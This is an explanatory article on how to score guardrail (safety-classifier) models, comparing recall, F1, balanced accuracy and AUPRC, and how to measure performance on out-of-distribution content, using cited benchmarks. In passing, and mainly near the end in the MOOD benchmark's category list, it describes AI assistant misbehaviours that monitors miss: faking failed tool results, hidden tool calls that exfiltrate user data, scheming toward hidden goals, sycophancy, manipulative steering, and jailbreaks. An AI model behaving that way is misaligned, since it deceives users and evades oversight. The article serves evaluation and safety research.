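# Composite scores for guardrail models: combining accuracy on unsafe content with accuracy on out-of-distribution content

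## Guardrail models and the numbers used to compare them

A guardrail model is a classifier that checks whether a message to or from an AI system is unsafe. It is also called a guard model or safety classifier. It runs alongside the system, usually a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model, and its output determines whether a message goes through. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a paper on moderation for Taiwan, describes the usual arrangement, in which the guardrail model intercepts the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and the system can then block the request or issue a warning. Some products also check the main model's answers, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out.

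People choosing between guardrail models often want a single score for each. That score is hard to design when it has to cover both how well a model recognises harmful content similar to its training data and how well it handles content unlike anything in that data.

### Inputs, labels and thresholds

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) is a fairly typical current example. It takes a prompt and, optionally, the main model's response, an image and a written safety policy. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" for the prompt, a separate label for the response if there is one, and, on request, a list of the violated categories. In NVIDIA's sample code, a user sends a photograph and asks how to steal money from the place it shows, and the assistant declines to help. The expected output is "unsafe" for the prompt and "safe" for the response.

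A guardrail model's label is often based on a probability. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guardrail models that output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. A conversation counts as unsafe if this probability is above a chosen threshold, which they set so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceeded it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe content but also flags more safe content. The threshold and the error rates that result from it are together called the model's operating point.

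Some guardrail models don't give users a threshold to adjust. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrail models and noted that commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail return a decision without a score. For guardrail models built on language models, a tester can approximate a score from the probabilities of the output tokens (the word fragments the model generates), but Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that such scores match the true likelihood of harm. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, for one model that reasons in text before it answers, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the testers allowed this model to flag only 1% of safe content, its ability to catch unsafe content fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

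### Four outcomes and six measures

A safe/unsafe decision has four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts of each for a guardrail model that labelled 10,000 prompts. "Positive" means "unsafe", as in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) and most work on guardrails.

| | Model's label: unsafe | Model's label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 560 true positives | 140 false negatives | 700 |
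| Safe prompts | 465 false positives | 8,835 true negatives | 9,300 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are unsafe, which is 7% in this case. That is realistic for ordinary chatbot traffic. Artificial Analysis puts the share of toxic prompts at roughly 7% in ToxicChat, a public test set of real user prompts, and Chu and colleagues built their Taiwanese dataset with 7.18% unsafe prompts to match natural conversation.

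Six measures follow from the four counts:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model labels unsafe: 560 / 700 = 80%. "Unsafe accuracy" means this quantity.
- Specificity is the share of safe items that the model labels safe: 8,835 / 9,300 = 95%. The remaining 5% is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe: 560 / (560 + 465) = 54.6%.
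- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts, that is twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error: 1,120 / (1,120 + 465 + 140) = 64.9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly: (560 + 8,835) / 10,000 = 94.0%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity: (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%.

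The same set of decisions therefore yields figures from 55% to 95%, all of them correct. Plain accuracy is the least informative of the six at this prevalence, since a program that labelled every prompt safe would score 93% and catch no unsafe prompts. In its teaching material for developers, Google advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data for this reason. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by giving each class equal weight, regardless of its size. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recall obtained on each class.

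F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the main score reported in most guardrail papers. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so excellent recall cannot make up for poor precision. As *RePolicy* (2026) states, the formula does not include true negatives, so the 8,835 safe prompts that the model let through in the example have no direct effect on its F1.

F1 also changes with prevalence. Suppose the same model, still with 80% recall and 95% specificity, labels 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe prompts. It produces 4,000 true positives and 250 false positives. Precision rises to 94.1%, and F1 rises by more than 21 points to 86.5%. Recall, specificity and balanced accuracy do not change. Real test sets differ in prevalence by about this much. XSTest, a hand-written set that tests for needless refusals, has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450 (44%), compared with 7% in ToxicChat.

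All six measures also depend on the threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guardrail model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so the choice of mode works like a threshold with two positions. On ToxicChat, the version with 8 billion parameters has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of labelled prompts, it has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The two test sets use different boundaries between safe and unsafe, so neither mode has the higher F1 on both.

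### Familiar and unfamiliar content

The source of the test items also matters a great deal. Data are in-distribution for a guardrail model when they are of the same kind as its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind, for example in topic, language, format or type of harm.

Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the model being tested. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a multilingual guardrail model and treats an existing test set, PolyGuardPrompts, as out-of-distribution for it. Both the test set and HaloGuard's own multilingual data are translations of English safety data, but *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that they come from different English sources and were translated and checked separately. This argument would not apply to a guardrail model trained on WildGuardMix, the test set's English source.

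A new language is the most obvious case of out-of-distribution content. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions written by health workers, lawyers, teachers and other experts in six African countries. Language models turned the questions into safety policies and dialogues, which the team had translated into ten African languages. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, had an F1 of 95.11 in English. Its F1 fell to 81.48 when only the dialogue was in an African language, and to 51.96 when the policy was too. Machine translation errors may explain some of the drop, although the team discarded pairs that scored badly on a translation-quality check. PolyGuard, a guardrail model trained for many languages, improved from 58.31 in English to 60.90 in the African languages, though it started much lower.

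Content can be out-of-distribution for a model even in a language the model nominally supports. Chu and colleagues give the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. A model's training data can include plenty of Mandarin but little Taiwanese usage.

Guardrail models are harder to test on new types of harm, because commercial models have already trained on vast safety datasets and an outsider can rarely be sure that a given harm was missing from them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models on a deliberately narrow dataset and holding back seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI assistant. Their guardrail model, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. It caught 82.7% of those in which the assistant tried to control the user, and 46.3%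 of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It caught only 0.6% of conversations in which the assistant lied about tools that were missing or had failed, and none of those in which the assistant supplied insecure computer code. The average drop is large, but the spread seems more informative, because "unfamiliar" harms range from mild variations on known ones to behaviour that the model completely fails to detect as harmful.

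*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reports that the model generalised robustly when tested on four randomly chosen risk topics that had been removed from its training data. This was probably an easier test, since the removed topics came from the same dataset as the rest, so the style of the prompts would have been familiar even where the subject was not.

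A guardrail model can do worse when the format of its input changes, even if the harm stays the same. One such format is the transcript left by an AI agent that uses software tools. In the test set *ATBench* (2026), a transcript contains the user's requests, the assistant's responses, the tool calls and whatever the environment sent back, and the guardrail model has to give one verdict on the whole record. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 85.24 on ordinary prompts from a standard test set, WildGuardTest, and 9.83 on ATBench transcripts. A version with 4 billion parameters did no better on the transcripts, at 8.28. The task is feasible, since AgentDoG, a model of the same size trained on such transcripts, reached 71.10. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some language models write before answering, cause a similar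 but smaller drop. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guardrail model WildGuard had an F1 of 86.37 on prompts and 59.63 on reasoning traces.

### From two figures to one

A good score on familiar unsafe content is therefore weak evidence of how well a guardrail model handles unfamiliar content. Buyers choosing a model and developers choosing which training run to keep care about both. They need to rank the candidates, and two separate scores do not always give a single ranking.

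A composite score is one number computed from two or more separate measurements. For this pair the general form is

composite = f(U, O)

where U is unsafe accuracy, O is OOD accuracy and f is some rule for combining them. Any sensible f rises, or at least does not fall, when U or O rises. What belongs in O is itself unsettled, since some researchers count correct safe/unsafe labels on unfamiliar items and others count how well a system detects that an item is unfamiliar.

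When one model leads on both measurements, the choice of f hardly matters, because no reasonable f would rank the other model higher. For example, Pham and colleagues retrained the small Qwen3Guard model on several formats at once, and its F1 rose from 85.24 to 85.56 on WildGuardTest prompts and from 9.83 to 66.40 on ATBench.

The choice of weighting matters when each model leads on one of the two scores. In the results of Abdullahi and colleagues, the guardrail model CultureGuard has an F1 of 86.76 in English and 67.00 with everything in African languages, while DynaGuard has 82.06 and 75.37. Let F1 in English stand in for U and F1 in the African languages for O. A plain average puts DynaGuard ahead, 78.7 to 76.9, but a weighted average with three-quarters of the weight on English puts CultureGuard ahead, 81.8 to 80.4. (These composites are calculated from the published F1 scores; Abdullahi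 and colleagues report neither.) The right weighting can't be determined from these scores, because it depends on who will use the product and how much harm a miss would do.

No standard formula for f exists. Artificial Analysis finds "no common standard" for evaluating guardrail models. Most publications report the component figures without combining them. Pham and colleagues put results for familiar and unseen formats in separate tables, and Abdullahi and colleagues give each language condition its own column. NVIDIA lists accuracy, F1 on harmful content and false-positive rates for its model, but no overall score. *BabelSafe* (2026), a paper on a multilingual test set, reports recall, false-positive rate and F1 for each model. Its results table highlights a low false-positive rate only if the model's recall is at least 0.5, so a model that flags almost nothing gets no credit for its low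 false-positive rate.

Some composites are reported without being called that, though. Feng and colleagues summarise each method by its average recall across all eight of their unsafe test sets, which is 38.8% for the guardrail model alone. One of the eight sets contains the familiar kind of unsafe content, so the average is in effect a composite with one-eighth of the weight on U and seven-eighths on O. The average across only the seven unfamiliar sets is 31.3%, again calculated from the published scores.

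## Measuring accuracy on unsafe content

Papers on guardrail models mainly report performance on unsafe content as recall on unsafe items, F1 with "unsafe" as the positive class, or area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Any of these could serve as U in a composite, but they leave out different errors. Scoring a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can expose these gaps. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" cannot tell harmful content from harmless content, so a good measure should give it a poor score.

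### Recall and the case for it

Recall is calculated only from unsafe items, so flagging safe items does not change it. A classifier that labels every item "unsafe" has a recall of 100%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes that a model can have high recall but low precision when it also flags many harmless records.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, argue that recall should be the main measure anyway. They tested 14 open models, with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters, on English prompts from four public datasets. They kept eight types of harm, including violence, hate speech and self-harm, and removed material on topics such as cybercrime and privacy. This left 79,331 samples, 54.7% of them unsafe:

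| Dataset | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 |
| Total | 35,938 | 43,393 |

All the safe samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each sample, and Harsh and colleagues counted those scoring above 0.5 as unsafe.

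The 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard had the highest recall, 84.0%. ShieldGemma had the highest precision, 82.2%, but missed 54.5% of the unsafe samples. GPT-OSS Safeguard, the largest model in the test, had a precision of 80.7% and missed 75.1% of them. Harsh and colleagues conclude that high precision can't make up for low recall, and that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content.

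Kang and colleagues also found that guardrail models tend to err towards false negatives. In their tests, the recall of Azure Content Safety did not exceed 13.2% in any of twelve subject areas. These results show that precision alone is a bad guide, but they don't justify relying on recall alone, because the 14-model benchmark is based on the untested premise that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

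Accuracy on unsafe content doesn't account for over-blocking, where a model flags safe content. Chu and colleagues report that false positives in their own deployments substantially worsened the user experience and raised maintenance costs. Harsh and colleagues don't list false-positive rates, but their tables give enough data to calculate them. Qwen Guard caught 83.97% of the 43,393 unsafe samples, or about 36,440. Its precision was 68.79%, so it also flagged about 16,530 of the 35,938 safe samples, or 46%. The same calculation gives 31% for Nemotron Safety, which had the second-highest recall (77.3%), and 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard. A figure in the paper shows different error counts for most of the models than its tables imply. By the tables, Qwen Guard exceeded Nemotron Safety by 7 points in recall and by 15 points in false-positive rate.

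Qwen Guard's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower than 46%, because most of the safe samples in this benchmark are borderline. About 28,500 of them have toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5. On the other 7,479, which score 0.3 or less, the false-positive rate works out to about 25%. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, 700 of which are unsafe, a model with that rate and a recall of 84% would still flag about 2,300 safe prompts along with 590 unsafe ones.

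Whether that is acceptable depends on the product. Artificial Analysis says a single miss can be unacceptable in settings such as clinical tools and child safety, while letting safe content through matters most in settings such as consumer chat and creative tools. The case for recall seems right for the first group, but it doesn't justify ranking guardrail models by recall in general.

Recall also depends on correct labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 apparent errors from two rounds of English-language tests. The developers, who were assessing their own model, judged that 77% of the false negatives were harmless items that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as harmful, such as obvious hyperbole and paraphrasing exercises. If 77% of the 140 misses in the earlier example were mislabelled, removing them would raise recall from 80% to about 95%. However, reviewing only the errors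 favours the model, because any mislabelled items that it flagged still count as successes.

### F1 and the constant classifier

F1 is the usual way to address the weakness of recall. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a Chinese-language guardrail model, uses F1 as its main measure because it reflects both precision and recall on harmful content.

F1 does penalise false alarms, but not always by enough to expose a constant classifier. Take a test set of N items in which a share p is unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. So:

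- recall = pN / (pN + 0) = 1
- precision = pN / (pN + (1 − p)N) = p
- F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

When 7% of the content is unsafe, as in ordinary chatbot traffic, this F1 is only 0.13. At 50% it is 0.67, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre but working guardrail model. In many safety test sets, at least half of the content is unsafe.

In the 14-model benchmark, Harsh and colleagues rescored every model after moving the toxicity cut-off for RealToxicityPrompts, which changed the labels but not the texts or the models' answers. The last two columns in the table below are calculated from their published counts and F1 scores.

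| Toxicity cut-off | Share unsafe | F1 of constant "unsafe" classifier | Models with a lower F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.951 | 14 of 14 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 0.885 | 14 of 14 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.707 | 8 of 14 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | 0.485 | 4 of 14 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.393 | 3 of 14 |

At the standard cut-off of 0.5, DuoGuard is one of eight models with a lower F1 than the constant classifier, scoring 0.693. It caught 64% of the unsafe samples and flagged 24% of the safe ones, so it was clearly responding to the content.

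Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about which items are positive maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. Suppose a test set has *a* positive items, a share *p* of the total, and the classifier flags *c* items at random. Its expected F1 is 2*cp* / (*a* + *c*). This rises with *c*, so it is highest when the classifier flags the whole set, where it equals 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

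They also proved that if an informative classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 it can reach. If that best F1 is 0.70, a developer maximising F1 would block anything with at least a 35% chance of being unsafe. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%, however much false alarms harm the product.

Qwen Guard's "controversial" label shows how F1 can favour flagging more content. Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, which raised the model's recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and its F1 from 61.3% to 75.6%. They cite the higher F1 as support for the choice. However, the false-positive rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 7% to 46%. Because this increase was slightly larger than the gain in recall, balanced accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.9%. Without this choice, Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth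 by recall instead of first.

F1 also depends on which class the tester calls positive. If "safe" is the positive class, the constant "unsafe" classifier has an F1 of zero because it never gives that label. *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of AI agents' transcripts, reports F1 separately for each class. It contains 400 unsafe and 136 safe transcripts, so the constant classifier would have an F1 of 0.855 on the unsafe class. To check that this imbalance was not behind the results, *HINTBench* also scored the models on five random subsets with 136 transcripts of each class. Two general-purpose models, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept an average F1 above 0.82, while most of the dedicated guardrail models were below 0.50.

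### The R-Judge audit

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same weakness in the headline score of an established benchmark. They audited four tests of AI agents' safety by running the official code on up to 22 models released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests measure how a model behaves as an agent. The fourth, R-Judge, gives the model a guardrail's job of reading records of what an agent did and labeling each one safe or unsafe. The models were general-purpose ones, not dedicated guardrail models, and 21 of them produced enough usable answers on R-Judge to be scored.

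R-Judge has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe, so p = 301 / 571 = 0.527. Its official score is F1. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models (between 0.30 and 0.57).

Wang and colleagues write that all five models distinguish safe from unsafe records. This is clear for some of them, such as Mistral-Nemo, which correctly passed 80% of the safe records and, judging by its balanced accuracy of 0.63, caught about 46% of the unsafe ones. The claim has much less support for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 is hardly better than guessing.

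F1 alone can make two very different models look equal. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the safe records, the best result of any model, and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, only 0.012 above that of the constant classifier, which flags everything. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B passed just 4% of the safe records, so it was nearly a constant classifier itself, yet its F1 was also about 0.70, calculated from its published specificity and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy separates the two clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, compared with exactly 0.5 for the constant classifier.

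This isn't a result of having too few records. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the records, the new F1 rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original. The ranking is stable, but it is a stable ranking of the wrong thing if the buyer cares about safe content. (They ran each model only once, so they could not measure how much its answers vary between runs.)

The choice of metric also affected how closely safety scores appeared to track general ability. The auditors compared 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, 0.40 for recall and 0.16 for specificity. By F1, more knowledgeable models looked considerably better at judging safety, but they were barely better at recognizing safe records as safe. The auditors also estimated the link between R-Judge results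 and whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. It was positive for specificity (0.41) and negative for recall (−0.46). Neither estimate was statistically significant, so the change of sign is mainly a reason not to draw conclusions from either one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Lipton and colleagues had already described this property of F1. They add that safe items still affect F1 indirectly, because turning a false positive into a true negative raises the score as long as the model has at least one true positive. They advise publishing all four outcome counts and not relying on F1 alone when handling safe items correctly matters.

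### Why some evaluators reject AUPRC

Recall and F1 describe a model's performance at a single threshold, while AUPRC summarizes it across all thresholds. To calculate AUPRC, the tester plots precision against recall as the threshold moves across its whole range, then measures the area under the curve. To avoid relying on a single threshold, Chu and colleagues used AUPRC, computed from token probabilities, to compare their Taiwanese guardrail model with the model they had built it from.

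A constant classifier scores lower on AUPRC than on F1. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains that the baseline for AUPRC is the share of positive items. On R-Judge, that would be 0.527, compared with an F1 of 0.690. This share varies between test sets, so AUPRC figures from different test sets are no easier to compare than F1 figures.

AUPRC averages performance over all thresholds, but users experience a guardrail model at only one. A model can therefore have a good AUPRC and still perform poorly at the threshold in use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) makes this criticism of averaged measures in general, and recommends checking how much a model catches at a very low false-positive rate.

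An AUPRC ranking would also have to omit the many commercial services that return no scores. Kang and colleagues therefore reported recall, false-positive rate and F1, which need only the final labels.

Another reason to avoid AUPRC is that it overemphasises precision at the expense of recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They define a mistake as a pair of neighbours in the ranking where the negative item scores higher than the positive one, and prove that correcting a mistake near the top raises AUPRC more than correcting one near the bottom.

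Correcting a mistake near the top of a ranking can raise AUPRC more than correcting one near the bottom. Suppose a guardrail model ranks four prompts from most to least suspicious, and their true labels are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe. AUPRC, calculated as the average of the precision at each unsafe prompt, is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. Swapping the top two prompts raises it to (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75, while swapping the bottom two raises it only to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. Either swap raises AUROC, the common alternative, from 0.25 to 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

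This weighting can be wrong for guardrail models, because the unsafe prompts most likely to be missed have low scores, and improvements there add least to AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues say that a measure should favour corrections at low scores when misses do more harm than false alarms. The argument for recall is therefore also a reason to avoid AUPRC, which is better suited to cases where false alarms do more harm.

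AUPRC, the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve, isn't a reliable substitute for F1 either. Flach and Kull showed experimentally in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that it can easily favour a model with a lower expected F1.

*Reasoning's Razor* repeats the usual advice to use AUPRC when few items are positive, because AUROC can look too good on such data. McDermott and colleagues disagree, arguing that the choice should depend on which errors matter most, not on how rare positives are. They also found that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher share of positive items. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of items were positive, selecting models by AUPRC improved results for the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, worsened them for the 1% group. Their tests on real datasets gave mixed results when the groups had similar shares of positives. A guardrail test set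 that pools several languages or types of harm could have the same problem if some of them have a much higher share of unsafe items than others.

### Composites built on unsafe items alone

Suppose a composite uses recall on familiar unsafe items as U and recall on unfamiliar unsafe items as O. A classifier that labels everything "unsafe" has U = 1 and O = 1. Every weighted average of the two is then 1, as are their product, harmonic mean and minimum. Changing the formula or the weights can't fix this, because both parts are measured only on unsafe items.

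Feng and colleagues' guardrail model has an average recall of 38.8% across their eight unsafe test sets. A classifier that flags every conversation would score 100% on this measure, but their 1% limit on flagged safe conversations rules it out. A program that met the limit by flagging a random 1% of all conversations would have an average recall of 1%.

Replacing recall with F1 in both parts is a partial fix. If half of each test set is unsafe, the constant classifier still gets a composite of 0.67. With balanced accuracy in both parts, it gets 0.5 regardless of how much of each test set is unsafe.

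Both parts of the test also need safe items. If the unfamiliar part contains only unsafe items, a guardrail model can get a perfect O by flagging everything unfamiliar, even if it would also flag every harmless message in a language missing from its training data.

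## Measuring accuracy on out-of-distribution content

The O in a composite score can come from three different measurements, and "OOD accuracy" could refer to any of them:

- Label accuracy on unfamiliar content is how often a guardrail model gives the correct safe/unsafe label to items unlike its training data.
- Recall on unforeseen failures is the share of unsafe items of new kinds that a model flags, at a threshold where it flags only a fixed share of familiar safe items.
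- Novelty detection is how often a system correctly recognises that an item is unlike its training data, whether or not the item is harmful.

These measures can conflict. Suppose someone sends a harmless joke in Swahili to a guardrail model trained only on English. The correct label is "safe", but novelty detection should flag the joke as "unfamiliar". If the product blocks everything unfamiliar, correctly flagging the joke results in a labelling error. The joke doesn't affect recall on unforeseen failures, which is calculated only from unsafe items.

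*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), a paper on OOD detection in general, makes part of this distinction. It uses "OOD robustness" for accuracy on shifted data and "OOD detection" for spotting problematic inputs so that someone can act on them, for example by asking a human to step in. It notes that robustness is often considered preferable because the system can keep running with little disruption.

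### Correct labels on unfamiliar content

Label accuracy is probably closest to what a buyer wants from O, since it counts both missed harm and false alarms. Including false alarms can greatly change a model's score.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller version of its model, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts in English but an average of only 1.9% across the other language groups. The higher recall outside English is misleading because the model also flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. Since it missed less than 9.5% of harmful prompts in every non-English group, its balanced accuracy in Indic languages must be between 61% and 66%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. The developers attribute the false positives to limited safety data in those languages, which leaves a decision boundary that is easy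 to push towards "unsafe".

Some released systems flag everything. *Safe responses matter* (2026) presents OutGuard, a guardrail for models that accept images as well as text, and compares it with several others. One of them, QGuard, rejected every request in the main test, whether harmful or safe. On familiar data, OutGuard's error rates were below 10% for both harmful and safe requests. On OOD data it was less accurate and refused more safe requests, but it still outperformed the alternatives.

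Guardrail models can also miss harmful content. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines whether a guardrail model can be trusted to measure a chatbot's safety in four languages. It compares the guardrail model's verdicts with 120 reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. These figures are rough because each language had only about 30 labels. The testers also took the Swahili answers that the guardrail model had not flagged, translated them into English, and had it judge them again. After this second check, the flagged rate for the original chatbot was 17.9%, which suggests that the guardrail model had been missing harm in Swahili, although translation errors could account for some of the new flags.

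### Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

Novelty detection gives some of the highest published figures, but they are hard to compare with label accuracy. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, describes a detector that examines the user's prompt together with the start of the main model's response. It works as follows:

1. The developer describes a category of OOD content in words, such as "impossible to answer".
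2. The language model Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and answers them all.
3. An encoder turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The detector fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the pairs that fit the category and another to the pairs that don't.
4. For a new pair Z, the detector calculates log(p₊(Z) / p₋(Z)), where p₊ and p₋ are its likelihoods under the two distributions. A high value means that the pair probably belongs to the OOD category.

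The detector repeats the last step as each word fragment of the response appears. It stops when the probability rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If neither has happened after 20 fragments, it treats the pair as in-distribution.

Tint tested it on three benchmarks. The scores below are F1 with OOD as the positive class, except for OR-Bench, where they are the average F1 over its categories. COOD is an earlier detector that Tint adapted for prompts.

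| Benchmark | Counted as OOD | Counted as in-distribution | PROOD | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | 560 prompts that need tools the model lacks | 300 ordinary instructions | 0.987 | 0.943 |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts in ten categories | Safe prompts that touch on toxic topics | 0.927 | 0.891 |
| AdvBench | 520 adversarial prompts seeking harmful help | Ordinary instructions | 0.934 | 0.871 |

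PROOD's best result, an F1 of 0.987, is on the TrustLLM set, which has no harmful content. In the other two tests, harmful prompts count as OOD. A typical OOD prompt in the TrustLLM set is a question about the current weather in Berlin. A guardrail model should label this "safe", but Tint counts it as OOD because a model without live data can't answer it. The F1 therefore isn't evidence that PROOD can tell safe from unsafe content, and using it as O would credit a guardrail model for blocking questions about the weather.

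The TrustLLM score should also be compared with that of a constant classifier. Because 560 of the 860 prompts are positives, a classifier that labels every prompt OOD gets an F1 of 0.789. That is well below PROOD's score, but above Llama 3 70B's 0.743 and close to GPT-4's 0.805.

PROOD's categories are also foreseen, because the developer has to name each one and generate examples of it. Tint acknowledges this as a limitation. The OR-Bench and AdvBench figures are closer to unsafe accuracy on harms the developer has already thought of.

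*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as novelty detection. Its system, T3, learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever differs from them, on the theory that harmful prompts are inherently atypical. For each benchmark, the paper reports AUROC and the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, one version of T3 had an AUROC of 0.994 and flagged 2.0% of safe prompts.

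The theory has a problem with harmless but atypical content, which most of the tests can't reveal. In the main experiments, the harmful items come from each benchmark, while the safe items all come from one held-out collection of ordinary instructions. A detector that merely distinguished social media posts from instructions could therefore do well on OffensEval. The multilingual test has the same design, with up to 800 harmful prompts per language but no separate set of harmless ones for each. T3's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one test set, but a detector that flagged every non-English prompt could also have scored well in 13 of them.

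Two other results suggest that T3 depends heavily on harmful text looking different from safe text. On XSTest, the same version had an AUROC of only 0.58. On pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the preferred and rejected answers can differ by a single word, no method, including T3, did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic material among the supposedly safe examples. They also point out that T3 caught harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98.

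T3 also did fairly well on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts are borderline. One version flagged 22% of them while catching 95% of the toxic prompts. But for this test T3 had trained on 3,500 safe prompts from the same benchmark, so the safe content wasn't out-of-distribution.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that evaluators should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, not by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs. This seems right for a guardrail composite, because intervention is needed when the guardrail model mislabels a message, whether or not the message is unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar messages is still useful if the product can do something other than block them, such as send them to a human reviewer.

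### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026, measures recall on unforeseen failures. The earlier results on narrowly trained guardrail models come from this benchmark. Its training set, which uses prompts from HH-RLHF, is restricted, so evaluators know which harms are new to a model.

Feng and colleagues checked that the seven held-back failures were new. They had a language model judge whether conversations matched a description of each failure. At least 92.8% of each test set matched. In the guardrail training data, 7.8% of conversations matched the description of one failure, and at most 2.9% matched each of the others. They attribute most of these training data matches to mistakes by the judge. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't pick them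 out by those features alone.

The seven failures are:

- Jailbreaks: the user hides a harmful request, for example by encoding it or presenting it as fiction.
- Missing tools: the assistant pretends that an unavailable or failed tool worked. In one example, it announces that it has created a playlist after the tool has returned an error.
- Hidden tool calls: the assistant uses a tool for something unrelated and doesn't disclose it. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails out the user's data.
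- Insecure code: the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a harmful hidden goal.
- Sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user to an extreme degree.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

Every monitor gives each conversation x a score S(x), which is higher for conversations that seem more unsafe or unusual. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold by the 1% rule described earlier. This rule limits false alarms on familiar safe conversations but not on unfamiliar ones.

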